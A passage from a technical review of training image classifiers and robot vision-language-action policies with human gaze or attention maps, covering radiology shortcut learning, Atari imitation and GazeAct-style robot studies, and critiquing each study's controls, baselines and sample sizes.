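Attention supervision is usually thought to help on new data because the model learns features that generalize better. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) gave this explanation in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, where they improved accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, on both familiar and new datasets. Ferreira and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Ordinary attention supervision gave them a small gain on other datasets, but with little sign of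 greater reliance on the highlighted words, and much of the gain came from having fewer runs that generalized badly. Training on random highlights would show whether any extra attention loss reduces the number of such runs.

The accuracy gains also vary widely between models. Kamp and colleagues tried attention supervision on 14 versions of their tasks with four models, and average F1 rose on six to eight of them, depending on the model. Their best result was a 14% rise in F1 for BERT when identifying arguments on topics absent from training. Two models that read only from left to right gained nothing on the same test.

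The choice of human attention map also matters. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) argues that merging annotators' highlights into one target hides reasonable disagreements about which words are hateful. On HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by marking every word that any annotator had highlighted than by keeping only the words all of them had highlighted.

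## Radiologists' gaze and shortcuts in medical images

A chest X-ray classifier can detect pneumonia accurately without relying on the lungs. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 case in which networks did well on X-rays from one group of hospitals and much worse on those from elsewhere. The networks had learned to detect a metal token in the corner of the scans that identified the hospital. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another, the token helps predict the diagnosis.

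The edge of the image, the edge of the body or a medical device can also become a shortcut. For example, patients already treated for a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, which is easier to detect than the collapse. *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a collapsed lung may occupy only 1.36% of an X-ray, and most of the rest looks much the same in every patient. Medical datasets are also small, so a network sees few examples that would contradict a shortcut.

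Recording radiologists' gaze takes less work than having them mark the diseased area by hand. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that recording gaze on knee X-rays took 31% to 60% less time than drawing boxes around the abnormalities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, put the typical cost of eye tracking at under $300. The tracker attaches below the monitor and records while the radiologist works with the usual software.

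Gaze can't rule out every shortcut, though. Radiologists rarely need to look at a token in the corner of the image, but they look at chest drains, so a gaze map may mark the drain as important.

### Masking the patches radiologists ignored

Ma and colleagues built their method, EG-ViT, on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Here a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 patches. EG-ViT uses gaze to hide most of them:

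1. Software keeps the radiologist's fixations, blurs them into a heatmap and shrinks the heatmap to 14 × 14.
2. The 49 cells with the highest values become 1 and the other 147 become 0.
3. The model multiplies each patch's vector by its mask value, so only the 49 most-viewed patches contribute to the early layers.
4. Before the last layer, the model adds the original vectors of all 196 patches back in.

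If $z_i$ is the original vector of patch $i$, $u_i$ is its state after the earlier layers and $m_i$ is its mask value, the last layer receives

$$\hat{z}_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } m_i = 0 \\ u_i + z_i & \text{if } m_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

The last step is meant to keep information about the whole image, such as how the patches relate to one another. But because of this step, the mask makes the background harder to use without blocking it, so the model can still use a shortcut there. The original vector of a token in the corner reaches the last layer, and a simple, bright object may be recognizable without the earlier layers.

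Wu and colleagues classify EG-ViT as a method that uses gaze only in training. A hospital could therefore run it without an eye tracker, but the background of new images would then be left unmasked.

Ma and colleagues tested EG-ViT on two datasets. INbreast has 410 mammograms, which a radiologist with ten years of experience read for the study. The other has 1,170 chest X-rays from the SIIM-ACR collection, 268 of them with a collapsed lung, and gaze data from three radiologists. The researchers compared EG-ViT with a plain vision transformer of the same size and with masks made by Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which image regions raise an answer's score. They also tried masks that kept a single 7 × 7 block around the highest value instead of the 49 highest-valued patches.

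AUC in the last column measures how well the model ranks diseased images above healthy ones (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

| Patches kept | INbreast accuracy (%) | SIIM-ACR accuracy (%) | SIIM-ACR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.13 | 81.20 | 74.46 |
| Block around the Grad-CAM peak | 83.13 | 82.00 | 57.71 |
| 49 highest in Grad-CAM | 83.13 | 82.40 | 64.18 |
| Block around the gaze peak | 79.52 | 84.00 | 65.90 |
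| 49 most viewed (EG-ViT) | 92.77 | 85.60 | 74.10 |

EG-ViT gained 9.6 points on INbreast, but the test set contained only about 83 images, so the gain amounts to eight more images classified correctly. A ResNet-50, an older kind of network with about as many parameters, reached 91.57% without gaze, classifying just one fewer image correctly than EG-ViT. The shape of the mask also mattered, as keeping a single block around the gaze peak made the model worse than using no mask.

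Using gaze raised accuracy on SIIM-ACR by 4.4 points but slightly lowered AUC, so it did not make the model better at ranking the images. A larger vision transformer without gaze did better on both measures, with 86.00% accuracy and an AUC of 86.67.

Ma and colleagues may have created a shortcut when they cropped the mammograms around the mass in diseased breasts and at random in normal ones. A random crop is more likely to include the edge of the breast, which could make the background a sign of a normal image. They also split the crops between training and test sets without regard to which image they came from. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues, the 410 mammograms come from only 115 patients, so the same patient may well appear in both sets.

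### Counting shortcuts by hand

Ma and colleagues compared EG-ViT's Grad-CAM heatmaps with those of the plain model to judge whether EG-ViT avoided shortcuts. The plain model's heatmaps often highlighted the dark background or the edge of the breast. The researchers checked all 410 mammograms by hand and found a significant improvement in 264 (64%). In 151 of these, EG-ViT's heatmap moved away from a shortcut, and in the other 113 it concentrated more on the area the radiologist had viewed.

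This check measures only plausibility, and it includes the images the model trained on. Occluding the background would have been a more direct test.

*Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, includes the control that EG-ViT lacked. The researchers masked patches using predicted gaze, so that the method would also work on images without eye-tracking data. They compared these masks with ones based on recorded gaze, Grad-CAM and random positions. They applied the masks to about half of the training batches. The shortcut columns give the share of images in which they judged that the model's heatmap highlighted something unrelated to the label.

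| Mask | INbreast accuracy (%) | INbreast shortcuts (%) | Scenes accuracy (%) | Scenes shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.35 | 50.00 | 95.12 | 43.40 |
| Recorded gaze | 93.98 | 37.50 | 95.60 | 39.31 |
| Predicted gaze | 93.98 | 38.29 | 94.50 | 35.85 |
| Random positions | 90.36 | 54.10 | 93.24 | 42.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.57 | 56.80 | 94.03 | 39.78 |

On mammograms, random masks slightly lowered accuracy and did not reduce the share of suspected shortcuts, while gaze improved both. This is some evidence that the content of the gaze maps matters, unlike that of the human maps in the HINT experiments. But with recorded gaze, the model classified only about three more test images correctly than with random positions, and about two more than with no mask. The unmasked model also scored much higher than the 83.13% that a model of the same size reached on the same dataset in the EG-ViT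 study. Most of EG-ViT's apparent gain on INbreast may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

On the scene images, which are photographs of places such as houses and skyscrapers, predicted gaze made the model's heatmaps look better but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that shortcuts, such as the sky behind a skyscraper, helped the unmasked model. This is plausible because the sky predicts the label just as well in test images from the same dataset. They could have tested this with photographs of skyscrapers without sky.

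### Putting the loss on a class activation map

Other researchers leave the image intact and add a penalty to the training loss. They use the class activation map, which shows how much each location in the network's last layer of image features adds to the score of a class. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature $k$ at a location and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, the map and the class score are

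$$A^c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \qquad S^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} A^c(x,y)$$

where $N$ is the number of locations. The score is simply the average of the map, so a penalty on the map acts on quantities that directly determine the answer. Attention weights often lack this property.

The network can still rely on a token in the corner of the image despite the penalty. Each location in the last layer contains information from a large area of the image, so the network can detect the token and represent it at a location over the lungs. The map would then look right even though the diagnosis still depended on the token, just as the representation of "superb" could contain information about "Hitchcock" in the film review.

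Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, wanted to reduce the number of labels doctors have to provide. They tested the idea on everyday photographs in ten categories, such as cows and airplanes, because gaze data was available for them. They trained a small three-layer network using the squared error between its activation map and the gaze map, with each map scaled to sum to one. The table gives AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs.

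| Training images | Labels only | Labels and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Saab and colleagues report that gaze can cut the number of labeled images needed by up to half. They base this on an AUC of 0.85 with 2,000 images and gaze, close to the 0.86 with 4,000 images and no gaze. With 8,000 images, gaze no longer helped.

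They also found that gaze helped most in the categories where the ordinary network performed worst, with a correlation of −0.85 between that network's AUC and the gain. Some of this correlation would appear even if gaze helped every category equally. Easy categories have less room to improve, and an unlucky run without gaze makes a category look harder and its gain look larger.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of map on medical images. Two radiologists graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-point scale while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The recordings included a lot of searching, so the researchers removed the stretches where the radiologists' eyes moved much as they did over healthy knees. This raised the overlap between the gaze maps and hand-drawn boxes from 31.9% to 40.2%.

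The maps were still noisy, so Wang and colleagues let the network learn how much to trust them:

$$L_{\text{ac}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 N}\sum_{x,y}\left(A(x,y) - G(x,y)\right)^2 + \log \sigma$$

$G$ is the gaze map and $\sigma$ is a number learned during training. A large $\sigma$ weakens the penalty for a mismatch, and the $\log \sigma$ term keeps $\sigma$ from growing without limit. After training, the network doesn't need gaze data.

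They trained each network with and without 100 gaze maps and tested it on 1,000 X-rays from other patients.

| Training images | ResNet-18 (%) | With gaze | ResNet-50 (%) | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.7 | 49.9 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| 400 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| 1,000 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 64.9 |

With 400 images and gaze, ResNet-18 came close to the 59.8% it reached with 800 images and no gaze. This roughly agrees with Saab and colleagues' estimate, and the test set is much larger than the mammogram test set.

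More gaze data did not always improve accuracy. With 1,000 training images, doubling the number of gaze maps lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.7%, while doubling the number of hand-drawn boxes raised it from 61.0% to 63.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that gaze and boxes work about equally well. They did not train on random maps or on a blob in the center of each image, though the blob would be a useful control because the joint is usually near the middle of a knee X-ray.

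### Generating a gaze map for each new image

Wu and colleagues object that a network guided by gaze only in training may fall back on shortcuts when it sees new images. Their network, GD-ViG, first predicts a gaze map from the image and then uses the map to make the diagnosis. It treats patches as points in a graph and connects each patch to its nearest neighbors, where the distance between patches $i$ and $j$ is

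$$\text{dist}(i,j) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_g\,(g_i - g_j)^2\, g_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the patch's feature vector, $g_i$ is its predicted gaze value and $\lambda_g$ is 3. For a patch with a gaze value of 0.9, the gaze term adds 0.03 to its distance from a patch with a value of 0.8, but 1.73 to its distance from one with a value of 0.1. Patches that radiologists would look at therefore connect mostly to one another.

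On SIIM-ACR, a graph network without gaze reached 83.20% accuracy, and the same kind of network with gaze reached 87.20%. On a set of 1,083 chest X-rays labeled as normal, pneumonia or heart failure, adding gaze raised accuracy from 75.70% to 85.05%. The published percentages imply that only 107 of these X-rays were used for testing, so the gain is ten images.

Like the predicted reading times in reward models, the predicted gaze map contains no information beyond the input. The gain could also come from the extra network GD-ViG uses to predict the map. Wu and colleagues did not test that network without gaze training. When Deng and colleagues ran that control for text, most of the gain remained.

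### Giving the model a radiologist's gaze path

Some classifiers take recorded gaze as an input, both in training and at test time. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) turns each fixation into a token that encodes its position, duration and start time. The tokens keep the order of the fixations, which a heatmap loses. The image patches attend to these tokens, and in one version the tokens also attend to the patches.

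The version of FixationFormer in which only the patches attend to the fixations reached 84.11% accuracy on the three-way chest X-ray dataset, compared with a published 83.18% for GazeGNN, the previous best method. When Beckmann and Risse trained GazeGNN under their own procedure, it scored only 71.02%, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points between runs. Differences in training can therefore affect accuracy far more than the 0.93-point gap between the published results. FixationFormer's image encoder had also been trained on a large collection of chest X-rays and reports, so it is hard to attribute its lead to the gaze path.

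Recorded gaze can also reveal the radiologist's opinion of an image. In the mammograms that Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied, the radiologist's gaze tended to scatter over benign masses and concentrate on malignant ones. A patch of normal tissue could have fewer than ten fixation points, while a patch with a lesion could have many more. A classifier that receives the gaze path may learn to read the radiologist's opinion from it instead of learning to use the image better. It would also need a radiologist to view every new image first.

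In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of using gaze on the same three-way dataset. Adding training crops from the areas the radiologist viewed longest raised accuracy from 70.97% to 71.86%. A network that also received the gaze map at test time reached 74.42%. Rong and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of the radiologist's fixations, which the crops largely miss, but the gaze map could also have leaked the radiologist's opinion to the network.

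### Gaze for birds and everyday objects

Rong and colleagues developed their methods on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They showed two similar species to volunteers who knew little about birds, then gave them three seconds to decide which one was in a new photograph. This encouraged the volunteers to look at features that distinguish the species. In 84.4% of the photographs, the volunteers looked longest at the body part that differed most between the two species.

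To check that these regions were informative, Rong and colleagues blanked out all but the 5% of pixels people had viewed most, then trained and tested a new network on what remained. It reached about 81% accuracy, compared with about 70% when the pixels came from a trained network's explanations. This shows that the maps contain useful evidence, but not that a network trained with them relies on it.

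Extra crops chosen by gaze raised accuracy on whole photographs from 85.58% to 88.00%. Crops chosen by Grad-CAM raised it to 87.68%, and crops chosen by another explanation method raised it to 87.73%, so nearly 90% of the gain required no human gaze. Machine heatmaps are a hard control to beat, as word frequency is for text, and they are much cheaper than an eye tracker and 25 volunteers.

Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, recorded the gaze of 20 people viewing enlarged versions of all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Their network combines each image with a path of 176 gaze points. Accuracy rose from 81.18% to 84.20% with a vision transformer and from 70.97% to 81.78% with a ResNet-50. The network needs gaze for each test image, so it could have the same leaks as the medical versions. The networks with gaze also had extra layers, which Li and colleagues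 did not test with shuffled gaze paths.

They present the gain as a way to avoid shortcuts. In their example, a vision transformer had learned to associate people with buses and horses, and its heatmaps highlighted passengers and riders. Their evidence that gaze corrected this is a set of selected images that the transformer got wrong and the gaze network got right.

### How the researchers tested for shortcuts

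None of these studies planted a shortcut or tested a classifier on images from a hospital not represented in its training data. Researchers could easily plant a shortcut by adding a marker to most of the pneumonia images in the training set and then to healthy images in the test set. If gaze supervision works as intended, the marker should mislead the supervised model less often than a model trained without gaze.

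| Study | Control heatmap | Evidence about what the model used |
|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues | None | Example heatmaps |
| Ma and colleagues, recorded gaze | Grad-CAM | Heatmaps checked by hand |
| Ma and colleagues, predicted gaze | Random and Grad-CAM | Heatmaps checked by hand |
| Wang and colleagues | None, but compared with boxes | Example heatmaps |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Example heatmaps |
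| Rong and colleagues | Two kinds of machine heatmap | Example heatmaps |
| Li and colleagues | None | Example heatmaps |

The heatmaps from Saab and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are especially weak evidence, because the loss trained those same maps to resemble gaze.

Center bias is another reason to want better controls. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which introduces a vision-language model pretrained on radiologists' gaze, examined 41 chest X-rays that five radiologists each read. In a 4 × 4 grid, the radiologists looked longest at the four central squares, which contain the heart and much of the lungs. A fixed central mask would therefore cover much of what radiologists look at and exclude any token in the corner, without eye tracking. The radiologists' gaze paths agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

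### Linking gaze to spoken reports

Newer radiology models often learn from images and written reports together. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning*, used gaze and speech recordings of radiologists describing chest X-rays as they read them. Aligning the two recordings in time shows where the radiologist was looking during each sentence, and the model, EGMA, learns to match the sentence to those patches of the image. Gaze used this way is more specific than a single heatmap because it links a location to a finding.

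EGMA was pretrained on 3,689 images with gaze and speech data, then fine-tuned on other chest X-ray datasets. With 1% of the labels for SIIM-ACR, its AUC was 90.78, compared with 88.84 for the best earlier model. With all the labels, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of gaze. They are also an easier test than applying a finished model at a new hospital, because EGMA was fine-tuned on the new data.

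EGMA treats every patch the radiologist looked at during a sentence as equally relevant. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) reports better results when patches that received more gaze get more weight.

### Eight readers and two outside datasets

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of transfer between hospitals. Five radiologists and three residents each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, the researchers blacked out the areas the reader had not viewed, which produced 5,685 masked images. They trained networks on the masked images, then froze everything except the final classification layer and retrained that layer on whole X-rays. At test time, the networks received whole images and no gaze data.

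The task was to grade lung disease from 0 to 3 on 2,897 X-rays, none of which were among the original 80. The table shows the average change in F1 over seven kinds of network, with ten runs each.

| Source of the masks | Masked images | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, average of eight | 680–720 | +1.87 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 |
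| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 |

The gain was statistically significant with gaze from groups of readers but not with gaze from one reader. More readers also meant more training images, and Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. The number of images probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the three residents did at least as well as the five radiologists with far fewer images. But that result is also little evidence that greater expertise made the gaze more useful.

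The averages combine very different results from individual networks. With masks from all eight readers, four of the five convolutional networks gained 10.4 to 14.8 points. One transformer barely changed, and the vision transformer got worse on all seven measures, even though EG-ViT had used gaze masks to improve the same kind of network.

Kittisut and colleagues then tested the networks on two outside datasets without retraining. On the first, with 6,054 cases, training on each group of readers raised AUC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On the second, with 1,938 images, no group made a significant difference, and training on a single reader lowered AUC by 1.4 points on average.

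The gain on the first outside dataset is the best evidence in this area that gaze training can help at another hospital, but it doesn't show that the readers' gaze was responsible. None of the 13 training setups (a baseline, eight individual readers and four groups) used random masks. Each of the 80 X-rays appeared with about 70 different areas blacked out, which could make a network less dependent on any one area wherever the masks fell. Ying and colleagues had seen a similar effect in VQA, where hiding random boxes improved accuracy on shifted data.

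## Robot policies trained on the operator's gaze

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images, a robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations in which a person steers the robot.

The operator has to watch what the robot is doing, so an eye tracker can record gaze without extra annotation work. Gaze could be especially useful because a demonstration shows what the operator did but not what they were reacting to. In an example from *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a driving policy trained with a camera that can see the car's dashboard from inside may learn to brake when the brake indicator is on, instead of when the traffic light is red.

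### Atari games with a planted shortcut

Researchers first combined gaze with imitation learning on Atari video games. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to predict where a player would look and gave its predictions to a second network that chose the moves. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) reports that a learned gaze model raised scores by 115% with *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of gaze and actions from 20 games.

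Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, report that AGIL's larger network alone improves performance. They kept the original network and added a loss that penalizes it for not attending to the places where the player looked.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new gaze data on 15 games and compared these methods with their own, GABRIL. GABRIL minimizes the squared error between a gaze map and the activity in the network's last layer of image features. The map includes where the player looked shortly before and after each frame, because people often look at something just before it matters.

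They also added a shortcut by printing the player's previous action on the training images. Players often repeat an action, so a network can copy the printed one instead of using the rest of the image. The table gives the average gain over plain imitation. OREO, which doesn't use gaze, hides randomly chosen objects during training.

| Method | Normal games (%) | Previous action printed (%) |
|---|---|---|
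| AGIL | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Saran and colleagues' loss | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| GABRIL and OREO | 21.9 | 29.3 |

Hiding random objects worked as well as GABRIL in normal games, but GABRIL did much better when the printed action offered a shortcut. The published scores imply that the printed action lowered the score in the average game by about 30% for plain imitation and about 22% for GABRIL.

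The medical studies lacked this kind of test. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not train on random gaze or on a blob in the middle of the screen, either of which might also have steered the network away from the printed action.

### GazeAct: from one camera to three

In GazeAct, Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of 20 people as they steered a real two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen. An eye tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. The operators produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or placing a syringe on a tray. Because they looked at the robot's camera images, each gaze point already has a position in an image the policy receives.

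The robot has a fixed camera above the workspace and one on each wrist. The operator sees one view at a time, but the policy receives all three, so Pani and colleagues had to transfer each gaze point to the other two:

1. They used depth measurements to locate the point in space, then calculated where it should appear in each of the other images.
2. They corrected this position by matching visual details between the images.
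3. If the transfer failed, for example because something blocked the view, they used a blob in the center of the image.

In 300 frames checked by hand, the transferred points were off by an average of 1.36 image patches, compared with 2.57 without the second step. Across five representative tasks, the transfer succeeded for 79.4% of targets on the left wrist camera and 71.0% on the right. The remaining targets were center blobs, which contain no information about where the operator looked.

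For each view, training then adds a KL penalty, $\lambda \sum_j G_j \log (G_j / S_j)$, to the usual loss for wrong movements. $G_j$ is the share of gaze on patch $j$, and $S_j$ is the attention from an instruction-based query to that patch in the last layer that combines images and text. After training, the policy needs no gaze data.

### Success in familiar and changed scenes

Pani and colleagues trained a policy called π0.5 with and without the penalty and gave each version 100 attempts at each of 18 tasks. Half the attempts used the same kind of setup as the demonstrations. For the other half, they changed the setup, for example by moving the objects, altering the appearance of nearby ones or adding unfamiliar distractors.

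| Conditions | Without gaze (%) | With gaze (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 55.8 | 66.8 | 11.0 |
| Changed | 40.3 | 50.3 | 10.0 |
| Overall | 48.1 | 58.6 | 10.5 |

Success rates rose on every task, by 3 points (hammering a nail) to 25 points (placing a cup on a plate). Many of the individual gains are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all 18 comparisons. The published confidence intervals cover variation between attempts but not between training runs.

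The gain carried over to changed scenes but was no larger there. The gaze-trained policy dropped 16.5 points when the scenes changed, and the other policy dropped 15.5. Gaze seems to have made the robot better at the tasks in general without making it less sensitive to changes in its surroundings. If gaze had mainly stopped the policy from relying on incidental features of the familiar setup, it should have helped more when those features changed.

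The method also worked with OpenVLA, a different policy, raising its average success on six tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%.

### Loss strength and uninformative targets

Pani and colleagues used six of the tasks to test how much the strength of the penalty and the content of the target matter.

| Attention target | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Recorded gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5 |
| Recorded gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0 |
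| Recorded gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0 |
| Predicted saliency | 67.2 |
| Center of the image | 55.5 |
| Uniform | 49.5 |

The penalty helps only within a narrow range of strengths. Making it ten times stronger eliminated the gain, and a very strong penalty seriously hurt performance. These six tasks also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, with an average gain of 14 points compared with about 9 on the other twelve.

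The central and uniform targets in the last two rows both lowered success. This is evidence against a pure regularization effect, in which any extra loss on attention would help. In VQA, by contrast, HINT had gained as much from random and inverted scores as from human ones. The robot policy trained on recorded gaze also beat the one trained with no target, so the harm done by the uninformative targets doesn't explain its advantage.

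Predicted saliency came from an existing network that estimates where people look in first-person video. It produced 7.7 of the 14 points of improvement without recording the operators' gaze, so over half the benefit may be available without an eye tracker.

No control uses gaze shuffled between demonstrations. A uniform target spreads attention over the whole image, and a central one never moves. Real gaze is concentrated in a few places and moves as the task progresses, which could help even if it pointed to the wrong objects. Training on gaze from a different task would test this. Gaze from the same stage of another demonstration of the same task would be a stricter control. If it worked equally well, the policy would need gaze to show only where cups usually are, not where the operator found the cup in that particular demonstration.

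### The same loss with predicted gaze

Earlier, in March 2026, two of the GazeAct researchers published a version of the method that requires no eye tracking of operators. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) describes training π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with gaze predicted from short video clips. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On three tasks with a real robot, success rose by 8 to 12 points.

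A λ of 0.001 again worked best, and the gain again disappeared at 0.01. The 0.001 used in GazeAct is therefore unlikely to have worked in its own tests only by chance.

On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick up a bowl from various places, the results depended heavily on the source of the target:

| Attention target | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| Uniform | 57.1 |
| Predicted from single images | 86.3 |
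| Predicted from video | 95.5 |
| Predicted from video, after training on recorded gaze | 94.8 |

As in GazeAct, a uniform target hurt performance. A predictor that sees only single images gave almost no benefit, perhaps because a single image doesn't show what the robot is about to do. A predictor that sees video raised success by 9.6 points, but half of that gain came from one arrangement, a bowl next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. The gaze-trained policy did worse on two of the ten arrangements.

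Training the video predictor on recorded gaze brought no improvement, whereas in GazeAct recorded gaze outperformed predicted gaze by 6.3 points. The people recorded for the March study watched simulated robots rather than steering real ones, which may have made their gaze less informative. A success rate of 95% also left little room for improvement.

The baselines vary more than the effect of gaze does. On LIBERO-Spatial, GazeAct's policy reached 57.9% without gaze and 69.6% with it. The March policy reached 85.9% without gaze after the same number of training steps. GazeAct recorded gaze on a single camera view in these simulations. If its policy also saw only one view, that could explain much of the difference, since blanking one camera lowered the March baseline to 56.3%.

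The March gain was about as stable across conditions as GazeAct's. On LIBERO-Spatial, it was 11.9 points under different lighting, 9.2 with camera noise, 10.8 with reworded instructions and 8.0 with one camera blanked.

### Gaze-VLM and the direction of the loss

The method began with models that describe video. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), Pani and Yang used about 33 hours of video from head-worn cameras, along with the wearers' gaze. They trained five vision-language models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. They then scored how close each description was in meaning to a reference written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

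Gaze raised the prediction scores by 0.089 to 0.105 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a second video dataset, without retraining, it raised them by 0.049 to 0.088. For one model, OpenFlamingo, the score rose from 0.653 to 0.751. The gaze version has extra attention layers, but adding similar layers without gaze raised the score only to 0.670, so the larger network isn't the main cause of the gain. Pani and Yang didn't train on shuffled or uniform gaze, so they didn't test whether the gain depends on the content of the gaze maps.

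Their loss sums $S_j \log (S_j / G_j)$, which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from GazeAct's. To see the difference, suppose the operator's gaze is split between a cup (0.49) and a plate (0.49), with 0.02 on the background.

| Model's attention to cup, plate, background | GazeAct's loss | Gaze-VLM's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

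GazeAct's loss is higher for the model that ignores the plate. Gaze-VLM's loss penalizes attention wherever people did not look, so it is higher for the model that attends to the background.

When Pani and Yang used a single gaze point per frame, OpenFlamingo scored 0.651, no better than without gaze. The full gain appeared only when they combined the points from a fifth of a second. This may be because a single small blob leaves nearly the whole image unviewed, so Gaze-VLM's loss penalizes attention almost everywhere. Consistent with this, a smaller blob lowered the score to 0.621.

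### Drawing the gaze point on the image

In *Gaze Prompts*, published in September 2026, Zhou, Yan and colleagues recorded operators through a virtual-reality headset and drew a crosshair on each training image where the operator was looking. When the robot works alone, a small network predicts the gaze point from the last three frames and the instruction, and the software draws the crosshair there.

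They compared this with Pani and Yang's attention loss, using the same recorded gaze. Each policy was based on π0 and attempted each task 50 times.

| Task | No gaze (%) | Attention loss (%) | Crosshair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of a named color | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
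| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Average | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The crosshair performed best on every task. The attention loss improved performance on four tasks but worsened it on the two longest, clearing the table and folding the towel. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because GazeAct's demonstrations were nearly as long and its policy improved on every task. Zhou and colleagues kept the original value of λ instead of tuning it for their robot, and because the useful range is narrow, this may have put the attention loss at a disadvantage. They also trained each policy only once.

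The researchers tested how much the bowl-stacking policy depends on the crosshair by removing it at test time. Success fell from 72% to 58%, about the same as with the attention loss and still 20 points above the policy trained without gaze. So more than half of the gain seems to come from what the policy learned during training. The drop is seven attempts out of 50, which could be chance. Some of it could also be because the policy had only trained on images with a crosshair.

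Separate policies for the ball-catching task used other kinds of crosshair. A crosshair at a random position gave 10% success and one at the ball's current position gave 12%, neither better than the 14% with no crosshair, so a mark on the image doesn't help unless it is in a useful place. Placing the crosshair with a simple formula that extrapolated the ball's path about half a second ahead gave 38%. Using predicted gaze gave 52%, but 50 attempts with each method are too few to show reliably that gaze is better than the formula.

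Gaze therefore seems useful on this task in large part because operators look ahead to where they will act. Almost a second before the robot's arm began to move, operators fixed their eyes near the place where they would meet the ball. When clearing the table, they typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it. A saliency map of what stands out in the current image would miss this information.

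### Attention overlap and tests of reliance

Pani and Yang measured how much of the gaze falls within the ten patches that receive the most attention. In the March policy, training raised this share from 19% to 51%. A similar measure rose from 42% to 68% in Gaze-VLM. Both increases show that training aligned attention more closely with gaze, as intended, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful. GazeAct offers only example heatmaps.

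The March policy's loss supervises attention from the instruction to the image, but the part of the network that produces the movements can also attend to the image directly. Information can therefore bypass the supervised weights, as in the tennis example. The rise in success shows that the training changed the robot's behavior, but not that the robot now relies on the patches the heatmap marks.

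An occlusion test could settle this by masking the objects the operator looked at, then masking other areas of the same size, and comparing how much the robot's movements change. None of the researchers ran one. The March study blanked a camera, which removes an entire view, and GazeAct reports only a combined success rate for its changed scenes.

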